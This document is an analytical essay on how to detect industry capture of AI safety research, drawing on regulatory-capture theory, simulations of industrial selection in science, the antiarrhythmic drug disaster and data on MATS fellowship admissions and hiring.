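# Observable signs of industry capture in AI safety research

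## What capture of a research agenda means and what counts as evidence of it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at its answers, and evaluation researchers test whether a model could, for example, help carry out a cyberattack or evade human control. Others work on law and policy. The field is small, with roughly a thousand people working full time in 2025 at organisations devoted to it.

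Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) have their own safety teams. University groups, nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do the rest of the safety research, often on models that the companies supply.

Outside the companies, most of the money comes from philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest donor, at about $409 million in 2025. Coefficient's main backers are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give the second-largest sum in 2026, $250 million. Company and charitable money also mix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the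 UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI lists among its principal supporters both Coefficient Giving and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body. A few donors avoid company money. The Astralis Foundation, for example, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

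Many newcomers enter AI safety research through a fellowship, in which a junior researcher carries out a project over several months with a stipend, a mentor and computing power. Nonprofits run many of these fellowships, and companies run some. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes an OpenAI fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and is open only to people from outside the company. OpenAI researchers mentor the fellows, who must finish a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

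AI companies provide part of the safety field's money, many of its jobs and most of its access to the strongest models, while the field's findings bear on whether those companies should continue as they are. Critics suspect that this dependence has distorted what the field works on. Testing that suspicion requires first defining what would count as distortion.

### A standard borrowed from regulation

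Scholars of government met the same difficulty with regulatory agencies. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that people diagnose it far too readily. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Later writers repeatedly cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected it. A motive justifies suspicion but doesn't prove capture. Showing that an industry benefited from a policy doesn't prove it either, since every policy benefits someone.

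Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims capture must do three things: give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that could turn out to be wrong; show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's; and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. This test is hard to pass. Even in the case they consider closest to passing, the control of airline routes by the now defunct US Civil Aeronautics Board, they find it hard to prove that the industry caused the shift.

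Zingales, in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, a chapter of the same volume, argued that economists who want a company's proprietary data must first earn a reputation for treating their sources nicely, which gives them much the same incentives as regulators. The same argument applies to AI safety researchers who want access to an unreleased model.

Agenda capture occurs when an industry's money, jobs or access lastingly shift a field's work away from the field's stated goals and towards what suits the industry. The parts of the Carpenter and Moss standard change somewhat when it is applied to research agendas instead of regulation.

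The baseline is harder to set. For regulation, Carpenter has suggested in the online publication ProMarket that the statutes a legislature has passed can stand in for the public interest. A research field has no statutes, but its founding papers, published research agendas and members' own rankings of what matters can serve instead, provided that whoever alleges capture states which of them they are using. The choice matters because people disagree about the field's goals. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk pushes aside harms already under way, such as the military use of AI. Someone with Shoker's priorities will see drift in the same work that someone worried about extinction considers true to the field's purpose. Researchers also change their priorities as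 they learn. Safety researchers turned to language models in large part because the models proved important, so comparing their work with the agenda of 2015 would wrongly suggest capture. The better comparison is with what researchers free of company ties would work on today, given current knowledge, though such researchers are hard to find in a field this small.

The larger departure from Carpenter and Moss is that agenda capture, as defined here, does not require intent. They require it, and accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think over-diagnosis is the more common error. But a company may redirect a field without anyone meaning to, by hiring the applicants it finds most congenial. Dropping intent raises the risk of false alarms, so causation matters more. A shift in the field that benefits the companies counts as capture only if it would not have happened, or would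 have been smaller, without their money, jobs or access.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does more good than no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. By analogy, a weakly captured safety field would still produce useful work, but less than it could. A strongly captured one would do net harm, perhaps by certifying dangerous systems as safe.

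### What falls short of capture

Industry can influence research without capturing it. If a company gives outside researchers access to a model and they study it instead of another, the company has influenced research, possibly for the better. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in lawmaking, where officials need the industry's technical knowledge.

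Capture is an outcome, so showing that a conflict of interest exists does not establish it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the written test for staff conflicts at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Under that test, a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment were METR to publish the full details. Bak-Coleman maps the staff moves and donations that link AI companies, charities and a dozen evaluation groups, and clearly thinks these links meet the test. If so, the map establishes that the evaluators have a legitimacy problem, which is Bak-Coleman's main concern, but not that any evaluation came out differently because of it.

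Honest agreement is the hardest thing to distinguish from capture, because the two can look identical from outside. Researchers and companies may hold the same opinion because the same arguments persuaded both. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that this is true of AI risk, since experts without company ties are just as worried as company staff.

Regulatory capture concerns government rules. It and the capture of a research agenda can reinforce each other when researchers advise officials, but either can occur without the other. A government may write lax rules while ignoring an independent research field, and a captured field may have no effect on the law.

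The best-known interview evidence on this link between AI research and rules comes from Wei and colleagues. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer presented a table of channels through which industry might influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, in 13 advocacy, and in 10 academic capture, meaning influence on policymakers through the academics they listen to. They described company grants that steer university labs, and a dependence on company computing power that favours research useful to those companies. Yet most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. The 10 interviews show that informed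 people consider academic capture an important channel, but the sample was not random and the table had suggested the idea to them. The question was also about policy, and the study did not measure whether any research agenda had shifted.

### When a company pays for what researchers wanted to do anyway

One of those interviewees, a former congressional staffer, said companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Support of this kind is hard to classify under any definition of capture.

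Industry funding can capture a field's research agenda without changing what any individual researcher works on. Suppose a company gives interpretability grants to twenty academics who would have worked on interpretability anyway. If another donor would have paid for the same projects, the company's grants free that donor's money, which may go to questions the companies would prefer nobody asked, making the field more varied. But if the twenty would otherwise have had to fit the work around their teaching, the grants let them publish more, train more students and eventually sit on hiring committees, while colleagues with equally good but less welcome questions fall behind. If the field's work drifts from its goals as a result, that is agenda capture, even though each of the twenty can truthfully say that nobody influenced them. Assessing the effect of the money therefore requires comparing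 how the whole field would develop with and without it.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *ea as a moloch nobody chose* places the start of capture earlier, at the point when funding compromises the recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the recipient is currently using that capacity. Under this definition, one could diagnose capture from budgets and contracts without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But it puts a field whose results are all sound in the same class as one whose results are distorted, and "conflict of interest" is already a good name for the vulnerability they share.

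### Selection, adaptation and filtering

A company influences research through selection when it funds or hires people who already hold a view it favors, without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) lists selection among several methods of influence that don't require fraud.

Adaptation is a change in a person's views or work after taking a company's money or job. Career hopes can drive it. The shorter version of Zingales's essay, Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, notes that many of the best jobs open to regulators are in the industries they regulate, so regulators risk their job prospects by offending those industries. But adaptation need not be corrupt, because people also change their minds when they learn something inside a company that outsiders do not know.

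Filtering means choosing which finished results to publish, delay or withhold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

Selection, adaptation and filtering can all produce the same published record. In an invented example, a company programme has 20 fellows who each write four papers. Half of all researchers in the field hold a view that suits the companies, but 80% of the programme's published papers express it. The programme may have admitted 16 fellows who held the view and four sceptics. It may have admitted ten of each, after which six of the sceptics adopted the view. Or it may have admitted ten of each and changed nobody's mind, but 30 of the sceptics' 40 papers were never published. The published papers alone cannot show which of these happened. Records of rejected applicants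 would help identify selection, and would also show whether sceptics had applied. Surveys of the same fellows before and after the programme would show adaptation, and a register of every project the programme started would show filtering.

### The company-friendly view

It is easy to misidentify the "view that suits the companies". The obvious candidate is optimism about AI, and it is the wrong one. The company-friendly view is any belief under which it is right for frontier AI companies to go on developing AI and for safety work to happen inside or alongside them. A survey could break it into statements for people to rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement:

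- Frontier AI companies should continue to train more capable models under present rules.
- The world is safer with a safety-minded company at the frontier than it would be if that company stopped.
- A safety researcher usually does more good inside a frontier AI company than outside one.
- Technical work done alongside development can make advanced AI safe enough without a halt.
- Researchers should take their concerns to the companies privately before criticising them in public.

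The survey should record each person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe separately, because a high estimate can go with either support for an AI company or opposition to it. The second statement depends on the difference between the risk with a careful company in the race and the risk without it, not on how high either risk is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% with the company and 35% without it has reason to work there. Someone who puts it at 5% with the company and 4% without it has reason to want the company closed, despite being less worried about catastrophe. (These figures too are invented.)

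In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI declared that the leading American models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News reported that both companies were also trying to shape the terms of that oversight and preparing to sell shares to the public. A survey that recorded only risk estimates would put both men in the same group as the companies' critics. Holding a company-friendly view is not a sign of capture either, since the view may be correct.

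### How much a trace can prove

A signature of capture is a measurable trace that is more likely if capture has happened than if it has not. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(trace, given capture) ÷ P(trace, given no capture)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of capture after seeing the trace equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the trace is not evidence for or against capture, however suspicious it looks.

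Two examples with invented probabilities show how much the strength of evidence for capture can vary. Most graduates of safety fellowships going to work for AI companies might have a probability of 0.8 under capture and 0.7 without it, since companies have the jobs, the salaries and the models. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, so a reader who began with a 20% belief in capture (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 22%. Fellowships rejecting critics of the companies more often than other equally skilled applicants might have a probability of 0.5 under capture and 0.05 without it. That ratio is 10, so the same reader should go from 20% to about 71%.

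Several weak traces together are still limited evidence of capture. Five traces, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of capture from 20% to about 33%, but only if they were independent, and usually they are not. For example, the need for access to frontier models could by itself explain why safety researchers join companies, write papers with company staff and study company products. A factor like this, which produces the same traces as capture would, is a confounder, and traces that share a confounder count for little more than a single trace.

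The evidence in the rejection example is strong mainly because of the condition "equally skilled". Without it, critics might fail more often because fewer of them had trained in machine learning, and the probability of the trace in an uncaptured field might rise from 0.05 to 0.3. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 1.7. Much of the work in looking for capture is setting conditions like this one, which rule out innocent explanations for a suspicious pattern.

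If investigators compared equally skilled applicants and found that critics were not rejected more often than others, that would also be informative. The ratio for that finding would be 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, and the reader's 20% estimate would drop to about 12%. Capture would still be possible because a programme can admit critics on equal terms and later change their minds or shelve their papers.

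## How funding can bias a field without changing anyone's mind

Philosophers of science call it industrial selection when a company chooses researchers for the results their methods tend to give. The standard account is Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), which takes a disaster in heart medicine as its example and uses a simulation to test whether entirely honest researchers could produce the same outcome.

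### The antiarrhythmic drugs

In the late 1970s many cardiologists thought that irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, and that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would therefore save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and held that the vast majority of people with extra beats needed no treatment. His group graded patients by risk, treated only those at high risk, and judged a drug by whether patients died.

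Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and they judged a drug by whether it reduced the extra beats. Extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe and they believe the two are linked. AIDS researchers, for example, have used counts of immune cells in place of survival. With a heart monitor, researchers could show within days or weeks that a drug suppressed extra beats. Showing that patients lived longer would take years and cost far more.

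Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive and that measuring the suppression of extra heartbeats would be enough. Cardiologists who disagreed attended, but none of them gave a talk on the question. According to Holman's *The Fundamental Antagonism* (2015), Lown's restriction of the drugs to severe cases would have removed nearly 85% of the patients the companies hoped to treat.

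In 1986, after years of industry funding, Morganroth advocated much the same methods as he had in 1978. Winkle did change, after one patient reacted badly to the drug encainide. He reviewed 140 other cases and found ten more serious incidents, some fatal. Journals rejected his paper three times before one accepted it, and the companies stopped funding him. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic kept their grants, published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Suppression of extra heartbeats became the field's default measure, even among researchers without industry money.

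The US National Institutes of Health eventually organised a proper test of the drugs, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It enrolled heart attack survivors and randomised only those whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had passed the surrogate test in these patients, yet those taking them died at about 2.5 times the placebo group's rate. The final count, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

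Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased cardiology without needing to corrupt anyone, but other evidence complicates that account. Holman's dissertation describes how 3M, which made flecainide, got a single dosing trial published six times, with different academics as lead authors. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, reports Holman's later finding that Morganroth used his position at the conference to block criticism of the surrogate. Holman also admits that it is often unclear whether the experts on the advisory panels held their views before they took industry money. Selection clearly played a role, but so did promotion and perhaps adaptation, so the case alone can't show that selection would have been enough to bias the field.

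A common defence of industry funding is that the researcher already held the view in question. In the 1960s a sugar industry body paid Harvard doctors for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. Two historians later objected to calling this a conspiracy, because the doctors had blamed fat before the industry approached them. An essay in Zócalo Public Square replies that this is how industrial selection works, with industry funding researchers whose existing views suit it.

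### A simulation with honest researchers

Holman and Bruner's simulation excludes bribery and adaptation by design. Its 20 researchers choose between withholding a drug, which succeeds in 50% of trials, and giving it, which succeeds in 45%. They do not know these rates, so in each round they run trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of connected colleagues. Funding has no direct effect on what they believe or which option they test.

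The simulated researchers differ in productivity, running 50 to 100 trials a round, and in method. Someone who counts suppressed heartbeats as a success will record a higher success rate for the drug than someone who counts survivors, even if both report their data truthfully. The simulation represents this by drawing each researcher's success rate for each option at random from a bell curve centred on the true rate. A wider curve represents more diverse methods. If the curve has no width, everyone's trials favour withholding the drug, but if its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, about 24% of researchers use methods that make the drug look better than no drug.

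A company then funds every researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin:

researcher's success rate with the drug > true rate (0.45) + margin (0.03)

Any researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48% qualifies for funding. The funding lets the researcher run extra trials each round and has no other direct effect.

Researchers also come and go. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs and random productivity, but learns a method from someone already in the field, and productive researchers train more people:

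probability of learning from researcher k = k's trials per round ÷ all remaining researchers' trials per round

Funding immediately lets the favoured researchers supply more of the evidence that everyone else learns from, and over time it lets them train more of the field's researchers.

Holman and Bruner compared funding for 0, 20 and 100 extra trials per round. The share of researchers who ended up choosing the better option fell as funding increased, and at every funding level it fell as methods became more diverse. Without any diversity, funding made no difference, because nobody's method qualified for it. Even without funding, many runs with moderately diverse methods ended with all 20 researchers choosing the worse option. A field that reaches a wrong consensus convenient to an industry may therefore not have been captured, since it might have reached the same consensus without funding.

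A simplified example shows how strong the training effect can be. Suppose 5 of the 20 researchers use the method the industry likes, and all 20 run 75 trials a round. A newcomer then learns the industry's method with probability 375 ÷ 1,500, or 25%. If the company gives those five researchers 20 extra trials each, the probability rises to about 30%. With 100 extra trials each, the probability is 875 ÷ 2,000, or about 44%.

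These advantages build up because newcomers who learn the favoured method also qualify for funding. If this continued until all 20 researchers used the same method, the chance that they had settled on the industry's method would be 25% without funding, about 68% with 20 extra trials and about 98% with 100.

### Why rewarding merit can make it worse

The bias in Holman and Bruner's model got worse when they added the obvious remedy, an independent funder such as a government science agency. The agency supports every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Researchers without company money run between 50 and 100 trials, spread evenly, so half of them qualify. A researcher with 20 extra trials from the company qualifies if they would have run more than 55 unaided, as 90% would have. The agency means to reward merit but ends up partly rewarding the company's earlier choices.

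They then tried a restricted policy, under which the agency ignores company-funded trials when deciding who qualifies for a grant. Researchers with company funding can still win grants, but only based on the work they would have done without it. This policy substantially improved the field's chances of settling on the better option.

Some evidence suggests that industry support attracts public money outside the simulation. Holman's later review article, *What, Me Worry?* (2021), cites research in which moderate engagement with industry raised academics' reputations and their success in winning public grants. Heavy engagement lowered their reputations, because colleagues began to see them as industry researchers. Another study he cites found that working with industry raised academics' output only until industry work exceeded 30–40% of their projects. The simulation has no such limits, so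 it probably overstates how far the advantage can grow.

### A company that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company knows from the start exactly how much each researcher's method favors its drug. No real company knows this, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that the whole result depended on the assumption. They replaced the fixed rule with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

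Their simulation has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. The company starts with no information and keeps two scores for each scientist, one for funding them and one for not. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if the funded work reaches a conclusion the company likes, and less likely if it reaches one the company dislikes. It learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, so half the time it chooses at random to keep exploring. All 100 scientists see the funded results and believe whichever hypothesis has the larger tally.

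The company still disrupted the consensus. When methods were diverse enough, it could lead the scientists to believe the opposite of the truth. It only had to know who had produced welcome results, not what methods they had used. The simulation has no newcomers and nobody's method changes, so the company did this just by increasing the volume of favorable evidence.

The design exaggerates the company's power because only funded scientists produce results. When the company is the only funder, its critics produce none. In Holman and Bruner's version, unfunded researchers keep running their 50 to 100 trials.

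The newer simulation also suggests a different remedy, a second funder that chooses scientists at random. With that funder present, methods had to be considerably more diverse before the company could pull the field to the wrong conclusion. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto prefer this to Holman and Bruner's restricted policy, which requires the agency to know whose work a company paid for, but researchers often fail to disclose such ties. Real funding lotteries usually screen proposals for quality first, then choose at random among those that pass. The 2023 simulation did not include a funder that rewards merit, so it does not test the finding that such a funder makes things worse.

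### What industrial selection would look like from outside

If industrial selection were the only cause of bias, funding would not change individual researchers. Surveys of their beliefs before and after they took the money would show no effect from it, however biased the field had become. Researchers' methods before their first grant would predict who received one, and those who later reached unwelcome conclusions would lose support, as Winkle did.

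The field's mix of methods would still change. In the 20-researcher example, the industry's method goes from 25% to 44% of all trials once the company adds 100 trials for each of the five researchers who use it, even though nobody has switched methods. Later, those researchers' students would add to that share, and unfunded colleagues might adopt the method because it had become standard. Independent grants, prizes and jobs would go disproportionately to people the company had supported, though this advantage would shrink if judges discounted work that company resources had made possible.

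A method that spreads, attracts money and wins prizes may have benefited from company funding, or it may be better than the alternatives. An investigator could separate these explanations by checking whether the method spreads as fast in countries or subfields where companies offer little support. If it does, its merits are probably enough to explain its success.

### Which of the assumptions hold in AI safety

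Selection requires disagreement about methods, and AI safety researchers disagree about many of theirs, for example about how much tests on today's models reveal about more capable ones. They also depend on surrogate measures. They can measure in an afternoon how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't yet measure whether its successors will stay under human control. Cardiologists could eventually count deaths, as they did in CAST, but nobody can run a similar trial for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a mistaken consensus about catastrophic risk might last much longer than the one about heart drugs did.

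A drug company wants to hear that its drug works, but it is less clear which results an AI company would want. An AI company often benefits from learning that its model misbehaves, because it can then fix the fault. Holman makes a similar point about oil companies, which pay for reliable geology because they need to find oil. The simulations fit AI safety best on questions where an honest answer could stop a product or a company, such as whether anyone should be training more capable models at all. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that funders can select researchers by the questions they ask as well as by their methods. A company could therefore support excellent work on fixing models and still bias the field by giving nothing to people who study whether to stop training them.

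Both simulations are also built on the assumption that the drug is worse, so whatever helps its supporters does harm. In AI safety, nobody knows whether the approaches that companies favour are worse than the alternatives. If they are better, the same process would help the field reach the right answer sooner. The simulations show that selection could bias AI safety research, but not that it has.

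Newcomers probably do learn from the most productive researchers, as Holman and Bruner's simulation assumes, and company fellowships may increase a company's influence on their training. In the simulation, a company influences training only indirectly, by making some researchers more productive, whereas OpenAI supplies the mentors for its fellowship itself.

The comparison is weakest on funding, because philanthropists supply most of the money outside the companies. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, plays roughly the role of the independent agency in the simulation. If it and other donors judge applicants by their publications without asking which ones depended on company help, they could unintentionally amplify the companies' choices.

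In the simulation, funding provides extra trials, which AI companies can provide directly as computing power and access to models. Computing power works much like cash, and a donor can buy more of it. Anyone can also pay to use a company's released products, so the company has little opportunity to choose who does research that needs only those. But experiments on an unreleased model, or on a model's private internal workings, are impossible without the company's consent. For these, the company's help takes a researcher from no trials to some, which is a bigger advantage than going from 75 to 175.

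Social media research offers a precedent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration on the 2020 US election in which Meta gave academics access to data that outsiders couldn't get. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta, they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such access advances careers, since large datasets help papers get into leading journals, and that those who benefit go on to become editors and reviewers. Records of refused requests for access would help show whether AI companies select researchers in the same way.

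The need for access to models also limits the remedies. A donor can award grants by lottery, but only the company that controls an unreleased model can let researchers study it. To reproduce the random funder of the 2023 simulation, a government would have to require companies to give access to qualified researchers they had not chosen.

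## Who is admitted to fellowships and hired

AI companies influence safety research most directly when their own staff decide whom to train and hire. Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from MATS, a nonprofit fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs junior researchers with established ones for 10 to 12 weeks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, calls MATS the field's largest talent pipeline.

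MATS counted 446 past and present fellows at the start of 2026, and its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* put the total at 631 later that year. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest cohort yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the programme has since moved to three cohorts a year. MATS says 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and many smaller nonprofits. MATS doesn't say how many alumni work for each, so the number who went to frontier AI companies can't be worked out from the 75% figure.

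### From applicant to employee

Applicants to MATS first describe their background, write short answers and name two referees. In the empirical track, which covers experiments with AI models, those who pass this stage take standardised tests of research judgement and technical skill. They then apply to "streams", each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants they want, often after interviews, and MATS matches their rankings with the applicants' own. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants.

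Mentors have much of the say over who gets into MATS, and many of them work for AI companies. An investigator should therefore start by recording mentors' employers, even though MATS tells applicants that it has "no financial stake in the AI industry" because philanthropists fund it. The investigator should then count the fellows under each employer, not just the mentors, because mentors supervise very different numbers of people. In the winter of 2023–24, for example, one Google DeepMind researcher supervised ten of the 63 fellows.

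Some streams now belong to one company. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes an "Anthropic Stream" in which a single application goes to all the Anthropic mentors. Anthropic opens the programme with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and main decision-maker. A similar stream in the summer cohort also included pitches from Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations.

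Applicants' own views are harder to record. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a fellow accepted by the OpenAI stream recalls writing about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams, eight of which rejected the application. The fellow thought the essay, a detailed research proposal, was the main reason for getting the 25-minute OpenAI interview. Such an essay could reveal what someone thinks of AI companies, but it would be a poor measure because applicants write to please the reader. MATS knows little about its mentors' opinions either. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had not surveyed them even on when they expect human-level AI.

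The mentor's employer matters again when a fellow looks for a job. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field and concluded that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references counted for little. A fellow with an Anthropic mentor therefore leaves with an endorsement that Anthropic's hiring managers know how to interpret. Such fellows would probably join Anthropic more often than others even if nobody there cared about their opinions, so a high rate of such hires is weak evidence of selection by viewpoint.

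Existing data on first jobs use categories that don't identify the employer. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned), and 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities (making AI more powerful). Safety staff at AI companies generally chose the alignment category, so the figures don't show how many respondents worked at those companies. When a reader asked for that number, MATS replied that it was researching alumni's employers separately.

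The capabilities category is blurry too. MATS listed three alumni under it, including two who replied late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, and one described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third worked with safety-boosting startups at an incubator. A useful register would list each person's employer, team and start date instead of their own classification of their work.

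The register would also need to follow people for several years. In a hand count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, so a first job may come two or three programmes after the original application. A rough estimate from the same profiles is that about 4.5% of alumni work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The register would miss people who join a safety team and later move to capabilities work unless someone checked again.

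### The dispute over the 2023–24 cohort

The argument over whether MATS steers people towards companies began with its report on the winter 2023–24 cohort. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three most popular organisations in a survey of fellows' career interests. Of the fellows' research, 44% was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control.

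The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its main purpose was to decide whom to invite to a career fair. A fellow might want to meet Anthropic's recruiters without wanting to work at Anthropic, and a fellow who planned to start an organisation had no way to say so in it.

One critic, who worked in AI policy, thought that government institutes, independent evaluators and new organisations would usually be better places for MATS fellows. The critic argued that the fellows' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". MATS chose the mentors and the mentors chose the fellows, so a programme with different mentors would have had fellows with different ambitions. The critic cited the ERA fellowship, which planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance and technical governance, as proof that this was possible. Another critic suspected that the applicants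 were already skewed, because funders favoured the kind of research that companies can host.

A Google DeepMind researcher who mentored at MATS replied that the fellows' preferences were sensible. Fellows who study interpretability will want to join the best interpretability teams, and the researcher thought Anthropic's was clearly one of them. Some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models. Company teams are also good places to learn engineering, whereas inexperienced people usually find starting an organisation very hard.

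MATS's staff said they had tried to broaden the programme. Before the summer of 2024 they approached 25 researchers in AI policy, governance and national security, and seven expressed interest. The staff believed that other fellowships had taken many of the governance mentors, and that MATS's association with the alignment community put others off. They confirmed four governance mentors for that summer.

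Both sides could be right, because people's research interests and career goals influence each other. The critic from AI policy conceded that people want company jobs because they like the research, but said they also choose their research with those jobs in mind. ERA's example shows that a programme can assemble a different mix of fellows, but not that MATS could have done so from its own applicants. Interpretability was still the most popular topic among the 1,331 people who had applied for the next programmes. This suggests that the preference partly predates admission, though people may also apply to MATS because they know it for interpretability.

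MATS noted in its report that it trained about 60 people at a time in a field of about 500 technical researchers, so it could unintentionally change the whole field by favouring one style of research. In the model of industrial selection described earlier, a method spreads this way, as newcomers learn it from whoever trains them.

MATS asked 12 advisers from nonprofits, company safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers to rate 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some who averaged between 5 and 7 for variety. It accepted relatively few of the prospective interpretability mentors. By 2026 it had a policy and governance track and was opening others for biosecurity and for founders. If mentors were the main cause of fellows' interest in companies, that interest should have fallen as the range of mentors widened. Repeating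 the career survey would test this, provided MATS compared applicants with admitted fellows.

### Ratings of "value alignment"

Kidd defended the 2023–24 fellows by citing mentors' ratings of their "value alignment", meaning how strongly the fellows were motivated to reduce AI risk. The median fellow scored 8 out of 10, and 85% scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant a fellow was partly motivated but might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

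A critic objected that many of the mentors who gave the ratings worked for AI companies, or closely with them, and so had made the career choice in question themselves. MATS then split the results by mentor. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or higher.

Company mentors rated their fellows' commitment at 7.3 on average, while other mentors rated theirs at 8.0. Company mentors may have been stricter, or their fellows may have been less committed, perhaps because company streams attract people who want a prestigious, well-paid job. MATS thought both explanations were probably true, while the critic considered the second much more likely. The ratings can't separate the two explanations because each group of mentors rated only its own fellows. If an outside panel had rated all the fellows without knowing who their mentors were,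 any remaining gap would have reflected differences between the fellows.

The numbers are also very small. The low scorers were about 15% of at most 63 people, so the 63% of them who had company mentors must be five people out of eight. If one of those five had had a mentor from outside the companies, the figure would have been 50%. About a third of all rated fellows had company mentors, so even if mentors' employers made no difference to the ratings, there would be about a 6% chance that at least five of the eight lowest-rated fellows had company mentors.

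The ratings also don't measure whether fellows view AI companies favorably. A fellow could deserve a 10 whether they wanted every frontier AI company closed or hoped to work at Anthropic. Someone who had no strong opinion about the companies and mainly wanted a good job could get a low score. The 63% figure therefore has little bearing on whether mentors prefer people who approve of their employers.

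### Fellowships that companies run

When a company runs its own fellowship, it chooses the fellows, pays them and supplies their mentors. MATS at least has outside donors and a mixed group of mentors.

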